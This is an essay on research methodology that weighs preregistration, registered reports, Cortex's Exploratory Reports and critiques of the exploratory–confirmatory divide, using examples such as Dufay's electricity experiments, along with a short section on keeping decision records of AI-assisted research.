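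Journals and the Peer Community service have become more open to studies without hypotheses. Chambers and Tzavella counted 14 journals that offered registered reports for qualitative research, none of which had specific rules for it. Syed and Frankenhuis report that guidelines for such studies now exist, and that the Peer Community service has guidance for a wide variety of designs. *Nature* also decided recently to consider plans for large-scale data collection. Researchers doing such studies don't have to predict what they will find, but referees still need to know how the researchers will gather and interpret their material.

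Chambers and Tzavella also recommend blinded analysis for researchers who cannot foresee every step of their analysis. Somebody hides or scrambles part of the data, such as which animals received the treatment, while the analyst decides how to clean and process the rest. The analyst can then respond to unexpected features of the data without being able to steer the result. This helps when a dataset is messy, but not when an unexpected finding means that researchers need to run a different experiment.

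### What a journal can promise

In-principle acceptance is a promise to publish a paper on an agreed subject. In the worm project, referees would have accepted a question about a protective chemical. It is hard to say whether that acceptance should cover a paper about worms that avoid their food.

The journal could promise to publish an answer to the original question and let the authors add anything else they found. The worm team would then be guaranteed a paper about its unsuccessful search for a chemical, with its best idea in the exploratory section. Registered reports already allow something close to this.

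A bolder journal could promise to publish the project whatever direction it took, provided the team followed its rules for choosing experiments and kept the log. The risk depends on the journal's selection criteria. *Cortex* and *Royal Society Open Science* ask at stage 1 whether a question is scientifically valid, and referees can judge that for a broad question and a sensible set of rules. *PLOS Biology*, where Dirnagl published his proposal, lists the importance of the question as its first criterion, and its editors cannot judge the importance of a question that the researchers have not thought of yet.

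With incremental registration or rolling review, the journal promises to publish only the next experiment, so it always knows what it is accepting. But the referees now know the project's earlier results when they decide. When they consider the feeding experiment in week 11, they know that the search for a chemical has failed. Referees who prefer exciting findings could keep approving experiments for projects that were going well and reject the next step for the others. A journal could limit this bias by guaranteeing to publish everything it had already approved, even if it turned down the next step.

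Reviewers who follow a project for months also become less independent. Chambers and Tzavella point out that stage 1 reviewers can already contribute so much to a design that they would deserve authorship if they had done the same work outside the review process. Someone who has helped choose five experiments would find it hard to criticise them impartially at the end, so a journal using rolling review would need at least one new referee for the final paper.

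Researchers can avoid all these difficulties by registering a question and keeping a log without involving a journal, which they can do today. But journals will then judge the finished paper by its results, so researchers will have the usual reasons to make those results look better than they are.

### What logging costs and whether it works

Laboratory scientists already keep notebooks, and Taylor & Francis' *Registered Report Guidelines* refer to a laboratory log for all published results. The extra work is mostly in making the entries clear to outsiders. If a team makes ten decisions a week and spends ten minutes writing up each one, logging takes about 80 hours over a 48-week year. Two working weeks a year seems bearable, but the log would have 480 entries, and a reviewer who spent a minute on each would need eight hours to read it.

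Many readers would not consult a laboratory log. Even specialists who compile all the evidence on a medical question often ignore trial registries, which are much easier to search. Nicholas DeVito's worst example at the Royal Society workshop was anaesthesiology, where only 12% of systematic reviews had searched a registry.

Evidence presented at the same workshop suggests that a loose plan may achieve little. Abel Brodeur and colleagues found no difference in signs of p-hacking between preregistered and unregistered randomised trials in economics, though trials with a full analysis plan seemed to have less p-hacking. Dirnagl's tentative rules look more like a bare registration than a full analysis plan. The log would add detail, but only after the researchers had started to see data. The evidence is indirect because the trials tested hypotheses, and the economists who wrote full plans may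 have been more careful anyway.

Dirnagl calls it "plausible, but so far unproven" that biomedical research would become less wasteful and more valuable if journals selected papers for their questions and rigour. The benefits of keeping a log also need testing. Researchers could randomly assign laboratories to keep one or to work as usual, and then have other laboratories repeat the main findings. They should also count the failed experiments that each group made public. Even if the logged findings were no more reliable, the logs might save other researchers enough wasted work to be worth keeping.

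### Decision records for AI-assisted research

Trattner (2026) makes a related proposal in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, published in *PLOS Biology* on December 3. Trattner observes that journals ask researchers to disclose that they used AI, but not which choices it shaped. Because AI systems now help researchers decide what to study, Trattner wants researchers to keep a short record of the choices AI shaped during the work, so that others can check them. In the worm project, the record might show that an AI model suggested separating the extract into 12 parts and that the team agreed.

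Researchers have a practical reason to record their use of AI as they work. They use it informally at many stages of a project, and Research Information's *As AI adoption grows, how should research record it?* warns that they may be unable to reconstruct afterwards exactly how they used it.

Software can do some of the recording. UC OSPO Network's *Who Did the Thinking* describes TRACE, an open-source protocol that runs alongside an AI tool and has been used in five research projects at the University of California, Berkeley. For each decision, it records whether a person or the AI proposed the approach, whether anyone had asked for the proposal, and whether the researchers accepted, revised or rejected it. Automatic records like these could replace some of the 80 hours of recording, but not the part about incubators and students looking at dishes.

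A separate framework with the same name, set out in *TRACE* (2026), is meant for teams that use AI in complex projects. Its developers say it may be less useful to someone working alone for a short time with little help from AI. They also warn that research records can contain personal information, unpublished ideas or restricted data, so each team needs rules about what to release. They report a positive experience with the framework but say they cannot confirm that it improves the quality of research.

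Turner (2026), in *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, argues against requiring authors to disclose their use of AI, although he agrees that AI used to conduct the research belongs in the methods section. His reason is that honest authors have to explain themselves and attract suspicion, while dishonest authors don't disclose, and no detector can reconstruct how somebody worked. The same objection applies to Dirnagl's log, because a journal cannot see what a researcher chose not to enter. But a dated entry is harder to revise after the results are in than a recollection written for the paper.

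## The case for a separate track for exploratory studies

Some reformers would let exploratory studies skip preregistration. They want journals to judge these studies openly as exploration, with the results in view. Referees could then see an unexpected result, such as an unexplained glow, before deciding whether the tinkering that led to it deserved publication.

The main example of a separate track is Exploratory Reports, an article type that *Cortex* launched in 2017. The psychologist Robert McIntosh introduced it in an editorial, *Exploratory Reports* (2017). According to the University of Edinburgh's *Cortex (Journal)* page, he edited the journal's Exploratory Reports from 2017 and also edited its results-blind format, Registered Reports, from 2014 to 2024.

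### Why *Cortex* added a second format

McIntosh blames p-hacking and HARKing partly on the belief that proper science tests predictions. Funders and ethics committees ask for clear hypotheses, and referees can get a paper rejected by calling it "insufficiently hypothesis-driven". Even well-meaning editors advise authors to strengthen a paper by rethinking its introduction.

McIntosh feared that preregistration could strengthen this belief. *Cortex* was planning to award badges for preregistration, and readers might see papers without one as second-rate. Most exploratory work also could not move into registered reports, which in the journal's experience suited direct replications and mature questions, where earlier studies tell researchers roughly how large an effect to expect. Researchers could in principle register an exploratory study, but McIntosh thought this could be "self-defeatingly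 complex and restrictive in practice".

The worm project shows how the complexity arises. If a team expects to make ten decisions in a row, each depending on a result with two possible outcomes, a complete plan has to cover 2^10, or 1,024, possible routes. Even that plan would probably omit the student's observation that the worms stay away from their food. Dirnagl avoids the problem by registering only tentative rules and logging the rest, while McIntosh uses no plan.

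*Cortex* was already publishing exploratory studies, including, by McIntosh's account, the first five research reports of 2017. He wanted a separate format mainly for transparency, so that authors would know they didn't have to present their work as a hypothesis test and referees would know not to expect a perfect story.

### The original rules

An Exploratory Report needs no hypothesis, and p-values are optional because McIntosh considers conventional significance tests arguably meaningless in exploration. He asks authors to show their data as fully as possible in graphs and to estimate the size of any effects, which helps others plan a test. Authors must upload their data when they submit the paper and make them freely available on publication. McIntosh directs anyone who can't or won't do this to a different article type.

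The standard of evidence depends on what the authors claim. If they present their results as provisional, they need an outstanding theoretical discussion that produces new, testable predictions. If they draw an empirical conclusion, they need stronger evidence than usual, and a small p-value alone is not enough, because any large dataset contains shallow patterns.

McIntosh suggests several kinds of suitable studies, such as a search through brain scans for correlates of a mental ability or a database of patients with a rare condition. He would also consider the "true story" of an experiment whose main finding nobody had predicted. In his view, forming hypotheses after seeing results is central to science, and it becomes HARKing only when authors falsify the order of events.

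However, he does not want authors to use the format to salvage weak experiments, offload random data or publish pilot work that they ought to follow up. The rule against salvaging may be hard to apply. Mathôt's eye-movement experiment failed to produce the predicted effect but showed an unexpected pattern in the comparison trials. Referees could disagree about whether a report of that experiment was a true story or a salvage job, and their judgment would probably depend on how interesting they found the pattern.

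### What referees lose by seeing the results

Exploratory Reports have neither the prespecified analysis nor the results-blind publication decision of a registered report. McIntosh relies instead on openness and on the fact that authors have less reason to present exploratory findings as predictions when they can publish them as exploratory.

*Not all pre-registrations are equal* (2022) welcomes new formats for exploratory research because they draw attention away from significant p-values and positive stories. But a chance pattern can look impressive even without a p-value. Suppose researchers examine 50 correlations between symptoms and brain measurements in 40 patients. If all the true correlations are zero and the 50 are independent, the strongest will still exceed 0.38 in absolute value in about half of such datasets. Many psychologists would find a correlation that size worth writing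 about.

With open data, referees can see that a team had at least 50 correlations to choose from, correct for that number, and check whether the pattern survives a different analysis. But they cannot account for datasets that nobody submitted. If ten teams each search a dataset like this, and the correction leaves each team a 5% chance of a false finding, there is about a 40% chance that at least one team has a false finding.

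Suppose ten teams search patient records and one finds something striking. If only teams with a finding submit, referees may receive that team's fully documented paper and never learn of the other nine searches. Results-blind review would give all ten teams the same chance of acceptance, but referees would have to choose among ten proposals to search patient records without knowing what any of them would find.

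*Cortex* does leave some room for exploratory studies that find nothing striking. McIntosh says a paper may be valuable mainly because its data are rare or useful to others, and a referee can judge that without giving much weight to the patterns in the data. For other papers, how interesting the results are still matters, so the format does more to make authors honest about how they found something than to change which findings journals publish.

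Authors also still have a reason to present exploratory work as confirmatory. They can send the same study to *Cortex* as an ordinary research report, or to another journal, and a successful prediction supports a stronger conclusion than a pattern found by searching. The new format removes the temptation only if editors and hiring committees value an open search about as highly as a successful test. In some fields, authors may have had little need to disguise their exploration. A biologist who refereed a related article in the journal *eLife* saw little pressure for confirmation but a lot for novelty, which labeling a study as exploratory does not reduce.

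### Publishing the searches that failed

*Open exploration* (Thompson, Wright and Bissett, 2020), an article in *eLife*, proposes two ways to make more of the search for hypotheses public. It argues that the standard paper encourages scientists to "feign omniscience", as if they had known the right hypothesis from the start. As a result, young researchers seldom see how others get from many possibilities to a question worth testing, and research groups waste time on ideas that others have already found to be dead ends.

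Thompson and colleagues first propose giving exploration its own methods and results sections in ordinary papers. These would cover the work that came before the planned test, including pilot studies and hypotheses that turned out to be wrong. One referee thought that separate sections would stigmatise exploratory work. Another asked how the sections would differ from reporting a pilot study, and the authors answered that exploration before a test can be much broader than a pilot.

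Their second proposal is for researchers to post exploratory analyses in a public repository, whatever the outcome, with the code, a description of the study and, where possible, the data. Each entry would have a permanent identifier so that others could cite it. Researchers could later survey the entries to see which analyses people had tried and where the choice of analysis changed the answer.

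If the nine unsuccessful teams posted their searches, readers could judge the tenth team's finding properly. But one referee called the proposal naive. The referee argued that exploration, like preparing the soil for a garden, is hard work with no value on its own, so nobody would be motivated to share it and hardly anyone would want to read it. The referee from biology saw merit in the idea but worried that a badly run experiment with a negative result might put readers off a productive line of research.

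Thompson and colleagues replied that news of failed experiments already spreads by word of mouth, where nobody can check whether the experiments were any good. That is a fair answer to the biologist, but it gives researchers no new reason to post their work. Thompson and colleagues also admitted struggling to find even one good example of an exploratory analysis shared the way they proposed.

### Searching widely and claiming little

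In *A call to accompany pre-registration with means to valuable and effective exploration* (2021), a group led by the psychologist Michael Höfler at the Technical University of Dresden proposes three criteria for good exploration. It should be honest, as full as necessary, and as efficient as possible, meaning that it should end in only a few new hypotheses that are probably true.

In *Means to valuable exploration*, Höfler, Scherbaum and colleagues (2022) would count only preregistered analyses as confirmatory and all others as exploratory, for the sake of honesty. They concede that this is unfair to researchers who properly tested a real prediction but didn't register it, but they think psychology has to accept that unfairness after so many exaggerated findings.

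There is a trade-off between fullness and efficiency. Höfler, McDonald and colleagues (2023), in *Means to valuable exploration II*, illustrate this with an invented set of 200 possible associations, of which six are both true and worth knowing. A narrow search covers 26 associations, of which four are among those six and 22 are distractions. A wider search covers 24 more but adds only one worth knowing, so the researchers get 23 extra chances of a false alarm for one possible discovery. Filtering the narrow search, for instance with statistical tests used only as a screen, removes 21 of the 22 distractions but also two of the four discoveries, leaving three associations.

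Höfler and colleagues think authors should usually do this filtering before they publish, because otherwise carefully screened results may get lost among poorly screened ones. Taken alone, this advice would bring back the problem of the hidden search, since a reader who sees three associations can't tell whether they came from 26 candidates or 200. So the group also wants authors to make the search itself public:

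- Researchers preregister the bare intention to explore, so that they can't later present the result as a test. If they have a plan for the search, they register that too.
- They record changes to the plan with version-control software, which keeps every earlier draft.
- They share the data, preferably raw, and all the code, using software that stores each analysis automatically so that nobody can leave out the unfavourable ones.

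The first two steps resemble Dirnagl's log, but the third depends less on researchers' willingness to write down their failures. The third step works best when the exploration is done on a computer, because software can store all 200 correlations but can't record a pilot experiment that nobody entered.

The group also advises journal editors to reserve space for exploratory papers and to require every abstract to list tested claims separately from newly proposed ones. This second measure would take almost no effort and would help people who read only the abstract. Höfler and colleagues also suggest that purely exploratory papers could omit the introduction and the deeper discussion. When a study screens a long list of possible risk factors for a disease, the reasons for including each one are weak. McIntosh, by contrast, wants provisional results to come with outstanding theory. For a broad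 screening study, Höfler and colleagues' advice seems better, because authors who must supply a theory will be tempted to invent one for whichever factor had the strongest result.

### How far the format has spread

Scheel, Tiokhin and colleagues (2021) report in *Why Hypothesis Testers Should Spend Less Time Testing Hypotheses* that Exploratory Reports began slowly, with *Cortex* receiving too few suitable submissions. They suspect that an open-ended format gives researchers little idea of how to do or judge useful work without a hypothesis test. They suggest that researchers find and work on the weakest link between a theory and its predictions, such as a vague concept or an unreliable measure. They warn that publication bias could affect this work too.

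Cortex widened the format in October 2021. Its *Exploratory Reports Guidelines* (2021) cover almost any groundwork that comes before a hypothesis test, including defining concepts, standardising tasks, checking assumptions and developing methods. Authors must now submit their analysis code as well as their data, except in rare cases where law or ethics prevents sharing. The journal generally requires effect size estimates. Authors may use p-values where they suit the study's aims, but not by default.

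The 2021 guidelines omit two of the original rules: that empirical conclusions need stronger evidence than usual, and that authors should not use the format to salvage weak experiments. Cortex instead encourages multiverse analysis, in which researchers run many defensible versions of an analysis and show how the result varies. Höfler and colleagues give the example of a diet that seems to improve quality of life (p = 0.001) until the researchers switch to a method less sensitive to extreme values (p = 0.45). The diet may help only a few people a great deal, which is a more precise hypothesis than the original. But multiverse analysis gives little protection against coincidence. A chance correlation among 40 patients may well survive every reasonable analysis of their data, so the stronger-evidence rule was worth keeping.

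No public count of Exploratory Reports seems to exist. For comparison, *Ten simple rules for writing a Registered Report* (2022) puts the number of published registered reports at more than 700, most of them confirmatory. *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research* (2023) says that a growing number of journals have introduced Exploratory Reports, but names only *Cortex*. In that survey, about 7% of the psychologists cited the devaluing of exploratory research as a drawback of preregistration, and about 13% saw it as a possible consequence of compulsory preregistration. Demand for a separate track may therefore be smaller than the critics' essays suggest, at least in psychology.

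*Nature* has since taken a different approach and extended Registered Reports to cover some of the same work. A team comparing two methods of processing brain scans could now submit its plan to *Nature* before running the comparison, or send *Cortex* the finished results. Submitting to *Nature* looks better for that team, because it can easily specify the comparison in advance and could publish even a dull result. But according to *Nature expands Registered Reports across all disciplines*, researchers who want to use existing data must submit their plan before they access them. A neurologist who has spent twenty years compiling records of a rare disorder, and has noticed something odd in them, has already seen the data and would need a journal willing to look at the results.

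## The case against dividing research into exploratory and confirmatory

Journals that offer Registered Reports or Exploratory Reports assume that editors can tell exploratory work from confirmatory work. Some psychologists and philosophers reject the division. The psychologist Mark Rubin (2025) points out that neither statistical theory nor the philosophy of science has an agreed formal definition of the division. If the critics are right, journals need another basis for deciding which studies they can judge without seeing the results.

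### The rule and its best defence

Most critics have in mind the version of the distinction in *An Agenda for Purely Confirmatory Research*, which Wagenmakers and colleagues published in 2012. A year earlier, the psychologist Daryl Bem had reported nine experiments that seemed to show people sensing future events. Choi, in *Preregistration and Predictivism*, notes that the experiments were an odd mixture (one used erotic pictures and another used habituation) and suspects that Bem selected the ones with significant results.

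Wagenmakers and colleagues argued that psychologists almost never commit to an analysis before seeing their data, and so are tempted to adjust the analysis until they get the result they want. They proposed that only preregistered analyses should count as confirmatory, and that researchers could run any other analysis as long as they called it exploratory.

Wagenmakers later defended the rule in *The Torture of Straw Men*, a reply to a critique by the methodologist Berna Devezer and three colleagues. The defence rests on the narrow claim that researchers should not test a hypothesis on the same data that suggested it. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had warned in 1956 that nobody knows how many comparisons a researcher exploring data has made.

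Wagenmakers also gives a Bayesian version of the argument, in which the researcher counts the same evidence twice. Suppose the odds of a hypothesis should be 1 to 9 before anyone sees the data, a probability of 10%. The data are five times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, so the odds should rise to 5 to 9, or about 36%. A researcher who got the hypothesis from the data may already consider it about 36% likely before running the formal test. If the researcher then multiplies the odds by five again, they become 25 to 9, or about 74%.

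The philosopher Deborah Mayo, who developed the idea of severe testing, supports preregistration but denies that using data twice always does harm. In *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), Mayo gives the example of police who search a whole database for a match to a criminal's DNA. Suppose the database holds a million profiles and an innocent person has a one in a billion chance of matching. If the criminal is not in the database, the chance of any match is about 1 in 1,000. A match is therefore strong evidence, even though the police had no suspect before the search. With a test that wrongly matched one innocent person in 20, the same search would produce about 50,000 suspects.

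Many psychology experiments, with a significance threshold of 5%, are closer to the second test than the first. Wagenmakers's rule is therefore a sensible default for them, but that does not mean every hypothesis suggested by data needs to be tested on new data.

### Theories that can explain anything

In *Arrested Theory Development* (2021), the psychologists Aba Szollosi and Chris Donkin argue that flexible theories are a better explanation for psychology's replication problems than confusion between exploratory and confirmatory research. In their view, a good theory is "hard to vary", meaning that it explains what it is supposed to explain, is consistent with other good theories, and cannot easily be adapted to explain anything else.

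The physicist David Deutsch, who popularised this idea, illustrates it with two explanations of winter. In a Greek myth, crops stop growing because the goddess of the harvest grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. A storyteller could replace the grief with anger, or the goddess with another god, and still explain winter. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted. This implies that Australia has summer while Europe has winter, and nobody could drop that implication and keep the explanation.

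When a theory can't be adjusted to fit the data, it hardly matters whether the data came first. By 1859 astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory predicted. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the excess, about 43 seconds of arc per century, without any adjustment to fit Mercury. Choi notes that scientists took this as strong confirmation even though the observation was older than the theory.

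Donkin and Szollosi, in *Unpacking the Disagreement*, argue that existing data can rigorously test an explanation devised afterwards. A good explanation has implications beyond the result that prompted it, and researchers can check those against what they already know. If such checks were worthless, they argue, every observation would have endless good explanations, but advanced sciences often struggle to find even one. They want researchers to be open about what they observed but consider the timing irrelevant.

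Defenders can reply that few theories in psychology are as rigid as Einstein's. Choi discusses an example from Gelman and Loken, in which a researcher expects Democrats to do better on a mathematics test about healthcare and Republicans to do better on one about the military. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher can say that men are more ideological. If it appears only among women, perhaps women are more sensitive to context. In either case, the researcher could present the hypothesis as a deduction from theory, and readers couldn't tell that the researcher had chosen it after seeing the data. Choi concludes that in immature fields it is useful to know when researchers formed a hypothesis.

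Choi also describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher that helps show when timing matters. Someone flips a coin 99 times and gets an irregular sequence of heads and tails. Peter predicted every flip in advance, while Adel wrote down the sequence afterwards. Both now predict heads on the next flip. Peter seems to have a reliable method, so we should trust his prediction, but Adel's has only a 50% chance of being right.

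The philosopher Marc Lange changed the example so that the coin alternates between heads and tails. Adel's prediction that the pattern will continue is then about as credible as Peter's, even though Adel made it after seeing the flips. Timing matters a great deal for an arbitrary sequence, because Adel could have written down whatever happened, but it matters very little for a simple one.

But a simple pattern can result from selective reporting. Choi imagines a researcher who flips a coin 35 times and omits 15 of the results, leaving 20 that alternate perfectly. A typical series of 35 fair flips switches between heads and tails about 17 times, so keeping one flip from each run of identical results would leave about 18 that alternate. Readers would notice the omission if the researcher had registered a plan for 35 flips. Donkin and Szollosi want researchers to report everything they observed,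 and a registered plan is one of the few ways to check that they have.

Szollosi and Donkin's objection is therefore a good reason not to treat a time stamp as proof of quality, but it does little to support the case against results-blind review. Before seeing the results, referees can judge how flexible a theory is by asking what the authors would conclude from the opposite result. The referees for *Comparative Political Studies* did something similar when they rejected papers whose hypotheses covered every possible outcome. But referees cannot judge an explanation that nobody has thought of yet. If a surprising result leads to an explanation that is hard to vary, the journal should let the authors make it their main conclusion.

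### When the unplanned test is better

Rubin and Donkin (2022), in *Exploratory hypothesis tests can be more compelling than confirmatory hypothesis tests*, make a more limited claim. They do not say that unplanned tests are usually more convincing than planned ones, only that some are. They accept that a result cannot support a hypothesis if the argument for the hypothesis already relies on that result. But they describe two ways in which an unplanned test can avoid this circularity:

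- One result suggests the hypothesis, and the researchers test it with a different, independent result from the same dataset.
- The researchers derive the hypothesis entirely from earlier theory and evidence, without using the result in the argument, even if the result prompted them to look for it.

In Rubin and Donkin's main example, a researcher registers a comparison of men's and women's self-esteem using a five-item questionnaire. A planned check shows that answers to the five items are not consistent enough with one another. The researcher finds that the fourth item is responsible, probably because of a mistake in its wording, and that the other four form a reliable scale. The planned five-item comparison and the unplanned four-item one give contradictory results. Rubin and Donkin say the researcher should favour the unplanned comparison.

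They seem right. Suppose the mistake reverses the meaning of item 4, so men score 0.3 points lower than women on it but 0.3 points higher on each of the other four items. The planned total would show a difference of 0.9 points, compared with 1.2 for the four good items alone. The bad item reduces the measured difference and adds noise.

The researcher could abuse this freedom by running the comparison with all five items and then with each item removed in turn, which gives six chances of a significant result. But the researcher can find the faulty item without using the difference between men and women, and anyone with the data can repeat the search. The search was unplanned, but the reliability test that prompted it was in the registered plan, so readers know the researcher had always meant to check the scale. The example shows that an unplanned test can be better than a planned one, but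 preregistration is part of the reason to trust the unplanned test here.

The second route is riskier. Suppose a treatment does nothing, a researcher measures 20 independent outcomes, and the literature contains a plausible theory predicting an improvement in ten of them. The researcher looks for a significant result among those ten and cites the matching theory. The argument for the hypothesis never mentions the new data, so it passes Rubin and Donkin's check for circularity. Yet the chance of at least one false positive is

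1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40.

Rubin and Donkin answer this sort of worry in two ways. They would compare the researcher's explanation with its rivals, so that a far-fetched theory would do badly. They also argue that researchers usually care about a particular hypothesis, such as whether the treatment improves sleep, and not about the chance of an error anywhere in the study. The sleep test on its own has a 5% error rate, which would reassure a reader who had always wanted to know about sleep. But most readers would hear about sleep only because it was the outcome that reached significance, and for them the relevant error rate is closer to 40%.

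Rubin and Donkin also argue that unplanned tests reduce the temptation to fake data, because researchers can instead choose a hypothesis that fits the data they have. They also worry that publicly committing to a plan makes people reluctant to abandon it, though they concede that nobody has measured how much this affects researchers. The argument about fraud applies mainly to ordinary preregistration, because with a registered report the journal has already agreed to publish whatever the data show.

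Defenders of preregistration do not object to sensible changes such as dropping the bad item. They disagree with critics about whether readers should automatically give unplanned analyses less weight, as Syed and Frankenhuis recommend for registered reports. In the self-esteem study, readers following that rule would give more weight to the worse test. Stage 2 referees could instead ask how easily the unplanned analysis could have produced a false result, and let authors base their main conclusion on it if that risk is acceptably low. Journals would not need to change their promise to publish.

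### Exploration as the mapping of unknown ground

In *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research (And Why It Matters)* (2026), the philosopher Uljana Feest and Berna Devezer object to the usual meaning of "exploratory", arguing that the 2012 paper's idea of it is both too narrow and too broad.

The division is too narrow because it covers only the analysis of existing data. Researchers also explore when they design an experiment, improve an instrument or build a mathematical model, and people who develop research methods do much the same. Data from an experiment that tested one hypothesis may be of little use for exploring anything else, because the researchers chose what to measure with that hypothesis in mind.

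The idea is too broad because it permits almost any analysis labeled exploratory. A researcher could calculate 200 correlations, report the three largest with meaningless p-values, and satisfy the 2012 rule by calling the work exploratory. Feest and Devezer see no reason to expect misused statistics to lead reliably to discoveries. They compare good exploration to an Arctic expedition, which needs a plan and proper equipment.

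Some critics of the division take part of their alternative from the statistician John Tukey, whose 1977 book *Exploratory Data Analysis* taught researchers to examine data with graphs and simple numerical summaries. He wanted researchers exploring data to describe what stays the same as well as what is surprising, and not to use significance tests. He valued exploration partly because it helps people design and analyse the next experiment.

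In the invented worm project, a researcher following Tukey would start by plotting the survival of every group of worms side by side, rather than looking for the smallest p-value among the 24 comparisons. She might notice that the groups on the top shelf of the incubator did best whatever they ate. She would then know to move the dishes around in the next experiment.

The rest of the alternative to this division comes from the history of science. In 1997 Friedrich Steinle and Richard Burian each published a paper on exploratory experiments. In Steinle's account, researchers doing such experiments vary one condition after another to find regularities, often before they have adequate concepts for describing them. He contrasted this with experiments in which a theory gives researchers specific expectations about the outcome. Burian wrote about the Belgian embryologist Jean Brachet, who used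 stains to find out where nucleic acids occur in cells. Brachet found that cells making a lot of protein were rich in RNA, before anyone knew what RNA did.

Feest and Devezer call this lack of settled concepts "conceptual openness". Researchers still start with some ideas, just as someone looking for food in a strange place already has some idea of what food looks and smells like, but may come back with a wider idea of what is edible. Good exploration, on this account, is the planned, systematic mapping of an unknown area, in which researchers state their assumptions openly and expect to revise some of them.

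### How Dufay found two kinds of electricity

Steinle has also studied the work of Charles Dufay, a French chemist who began experimenting with electricity in 1733. People had known since antiquity that rubbed amber attracts light objects such as straw. By Dufay's time they had found the same effect in glass, sealing wax and other materials, but they had not agreed on which materials could become electric or why.

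Dufay began by rubbing many more substances, including woods, stones, resins and cloth, which he first warmed and dried because moisture spoiled the effect. He concluded that rubbing could make almost any solid except metal electric. He also tested a suggestion by the English experimenter Stephen Gray that an object's colour affects how strongly electricity attracts it. Ribbons dyed different colours behaved differently, but shining coloured light on undyed material made no difference, so Dufay attributed the effect to the dyes.

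Dufay then turned to repulsion, which earlier experimenters had seen but not understood. When he dropped a piece of gold leaf near a rubbed glass tube, the tube attracted the leaf until they touched and then pushed it away, so he could keep it floating in the air. He inferred that the leaf had picked up electricity from the glass and that electrified objects repel one another.

If so, any other electrified object should also have repelled the floating leaf. Dufay held a rubbed piece of copal, a hard tree resin, near the leaf, and it attracted the leaf instead. Amber and sealing wax did the same, while rubbed glass and rock crystal repelled it.

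Dufay decided there must be two kinds of electricity, which he called vitreous, after glass, and resinous, after materials like copal and amber. Objects with the same kind repel each other, and objects with different kinds attract. He then used the idea to classify new materials by giving a silk thread resinous electricity, holding a rubbed object near it, and seeing whether the object attracted or repelled the thread. Later experimenters found that the kind of electricity also depends on what does the rubbing, and physicists now speak of positive and negative charge.

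Dufay could have registered much of his procedure, though not a hypothesis about two electricities, since that concept did not exist when he started. A referee could have checked whether his list of materials was long enough, whether he had a way to keep them dry, and whether a thread or gold leaf would respond to weak electricity. The length of the list mattered because an experimenter who used only glass would have gone on believing that electrified objects always repel one another.

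### What referees could judge in advance

If Feest and Devezer are right, referees can partly judge an exploration before it begins. They can ask how much of the unknown area the researchers will cover, how good their instruments are, and what they assume. This weakens the critics' argument that a referee without a hypothesis or results has almost nothing to assess. It also weakens McIntosh's case for a track in which referees judge exploration after seeing the results.

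Lindsay's imagined plan for Jane Goodall, to watch chimpanzees and take notes, would do badly by this standard. A better plan could state how many animals she would follow, at what hours and in which seasons, and how she would tell them apart. A referee might have asked whether feeding the animals would change their behaviour, as critics later argued the bananas Goodall provided at Gombe had done. Similarly, referees choosing among ten proposals to search patient records could compare the number of patients, the quality of the measurements and the breadth of each search.

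Some psychologists already design experiments along these lines. Feest and Devezer cite a proposal by Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues to map the whole range of possible experiments on a question. Suppose a team wants to know when people cooperate and can vary group size, stakes, number of rounds and amount of communication. With five settings for each, there are 625 (5^4) possible experiments. A team that can run only 60 could say in advance how it will choose them, and referees could check whether the choice leaves large gaps. The finished map would be useful even if most of it showed no effect.

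Even a search with good coverage can produce false positives. If the team tested each of the 60 experiments at the 5% level and there were no real effects, it would expect three. Dufay could check a doubtful result by rubbing another piece of copal, but a psychologist may need hundreds of new participants. Feest and Devezer's account therefore works best as an addition to Wagenmakers's rule, which limits what researchers may conclude from a search.

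A defender of the 2012 rule could say that it was never meant to do more than that, and Wagenmakers has said that statistics are welcome in exploratory projects as long as researchers acknowledge that they are exploring. Feest and Devezer anticipate the reply that the dispute is only about a word. They answer that treating any search through leftover data as exploration encourages poor research, because it lets researchers avoid asking whether the data are relevant. That is a serious problem for a journal choosing among exploratory studies, because the label "exploratory" does not help an editor tell a careful search from a careless one.

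Their definition could exclude useful findings made by accident. Mathôt's team found its unexpected pattern in trials included only for comparison, so the analysis might not count as exploratory research by this standard, even though the pattern was worth following up. A journal that accepted only systematic mapping would need to make room for such accidental findings, as registered reports do with their exploratory sections.

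Referees also cannot tell from coverage whether an area is worth mapping. They can check coverage only for conditions somebody has thought of varying, which is a problem when nobody yet has the right concepts. In the 1940s, a referee could have asked the scientists who exposed bacteria to ultraviolet light to try more strains or a wider range of doses, but hardly anyone would have thought to ask how close the plates were to the window. A plan could allow for some of this ignorance by setting aside, say, a tenth of the plates for whatever variations people in the laboratory wanted to try.

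## Developing methods and tools: can a plan come first?

Dufay could have listed his materials before he rubbed any of them, but people who build a new method can't list its versions in advance, because each one depends on what went wrong with the last. The team behind the polymerase chain reaction had to change enzymes partway through, so a plan written at the start would have described a procedure they later abandoned.

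Once a method exists, however, people can plan in advance how to test whether it works. *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields* (Lange, Wilcke and colleagues, 2025) bases its account of methods research on this difference between developing a method and testing it.

### Creating a method and evaluating it

Lange and colleagues point out that "method development" covers two activities. Creating a method means inventing a procedure and defining it precisely, along with any informal trials that guide the inventor. Evaluating it means systematically studying how the finished procedure behaves on simulated or real data. They apply "exploratory" and "confirmatory" only to evaluation.

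An exploratory evaluation might compare several methods without expecting any particular result, while a confirmatory one might test the claim that one method is on average twice as fast as another. Lange and colleagues adapted a table that Dirnagl had made for preclinical research to show what each kind of evaluation needs. These are some of its rows, with more plus signs for greater emphasis:

| Feature | Exploratory | Confirmatory |
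|---|---|---|
| Developing and adapting methods | +++ | + |
| Detailed protocol before the study | + | +++ |
| Preregistration | + | +++ |
| Neutrality between the methods | + | +++ |
| Finding what might work | +++ | + |
| Weeding out false positives | + | +++ |
| Results that apply more widely | – | ++ |
| Transparent, detailed reporting | +++ | +++ |

Most of the differences between exploratory and confirmatory research arise because researchers who are exploring don't want to miss a promising method, while those who are confirming don't want to recommend a useless one.

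Most new methods appear in papers that also contain their first evaluation. Lange and colleagues argue that such an evaluation can hardly ever be confirmatory, even if the authors say what they expect. Nobody yet knows enough about the method to plan a proper test. The inventors know their own method better than its rivals and want it to do better. They may also have used the test data while building the method, or tailored the method to what they already knew about the data.

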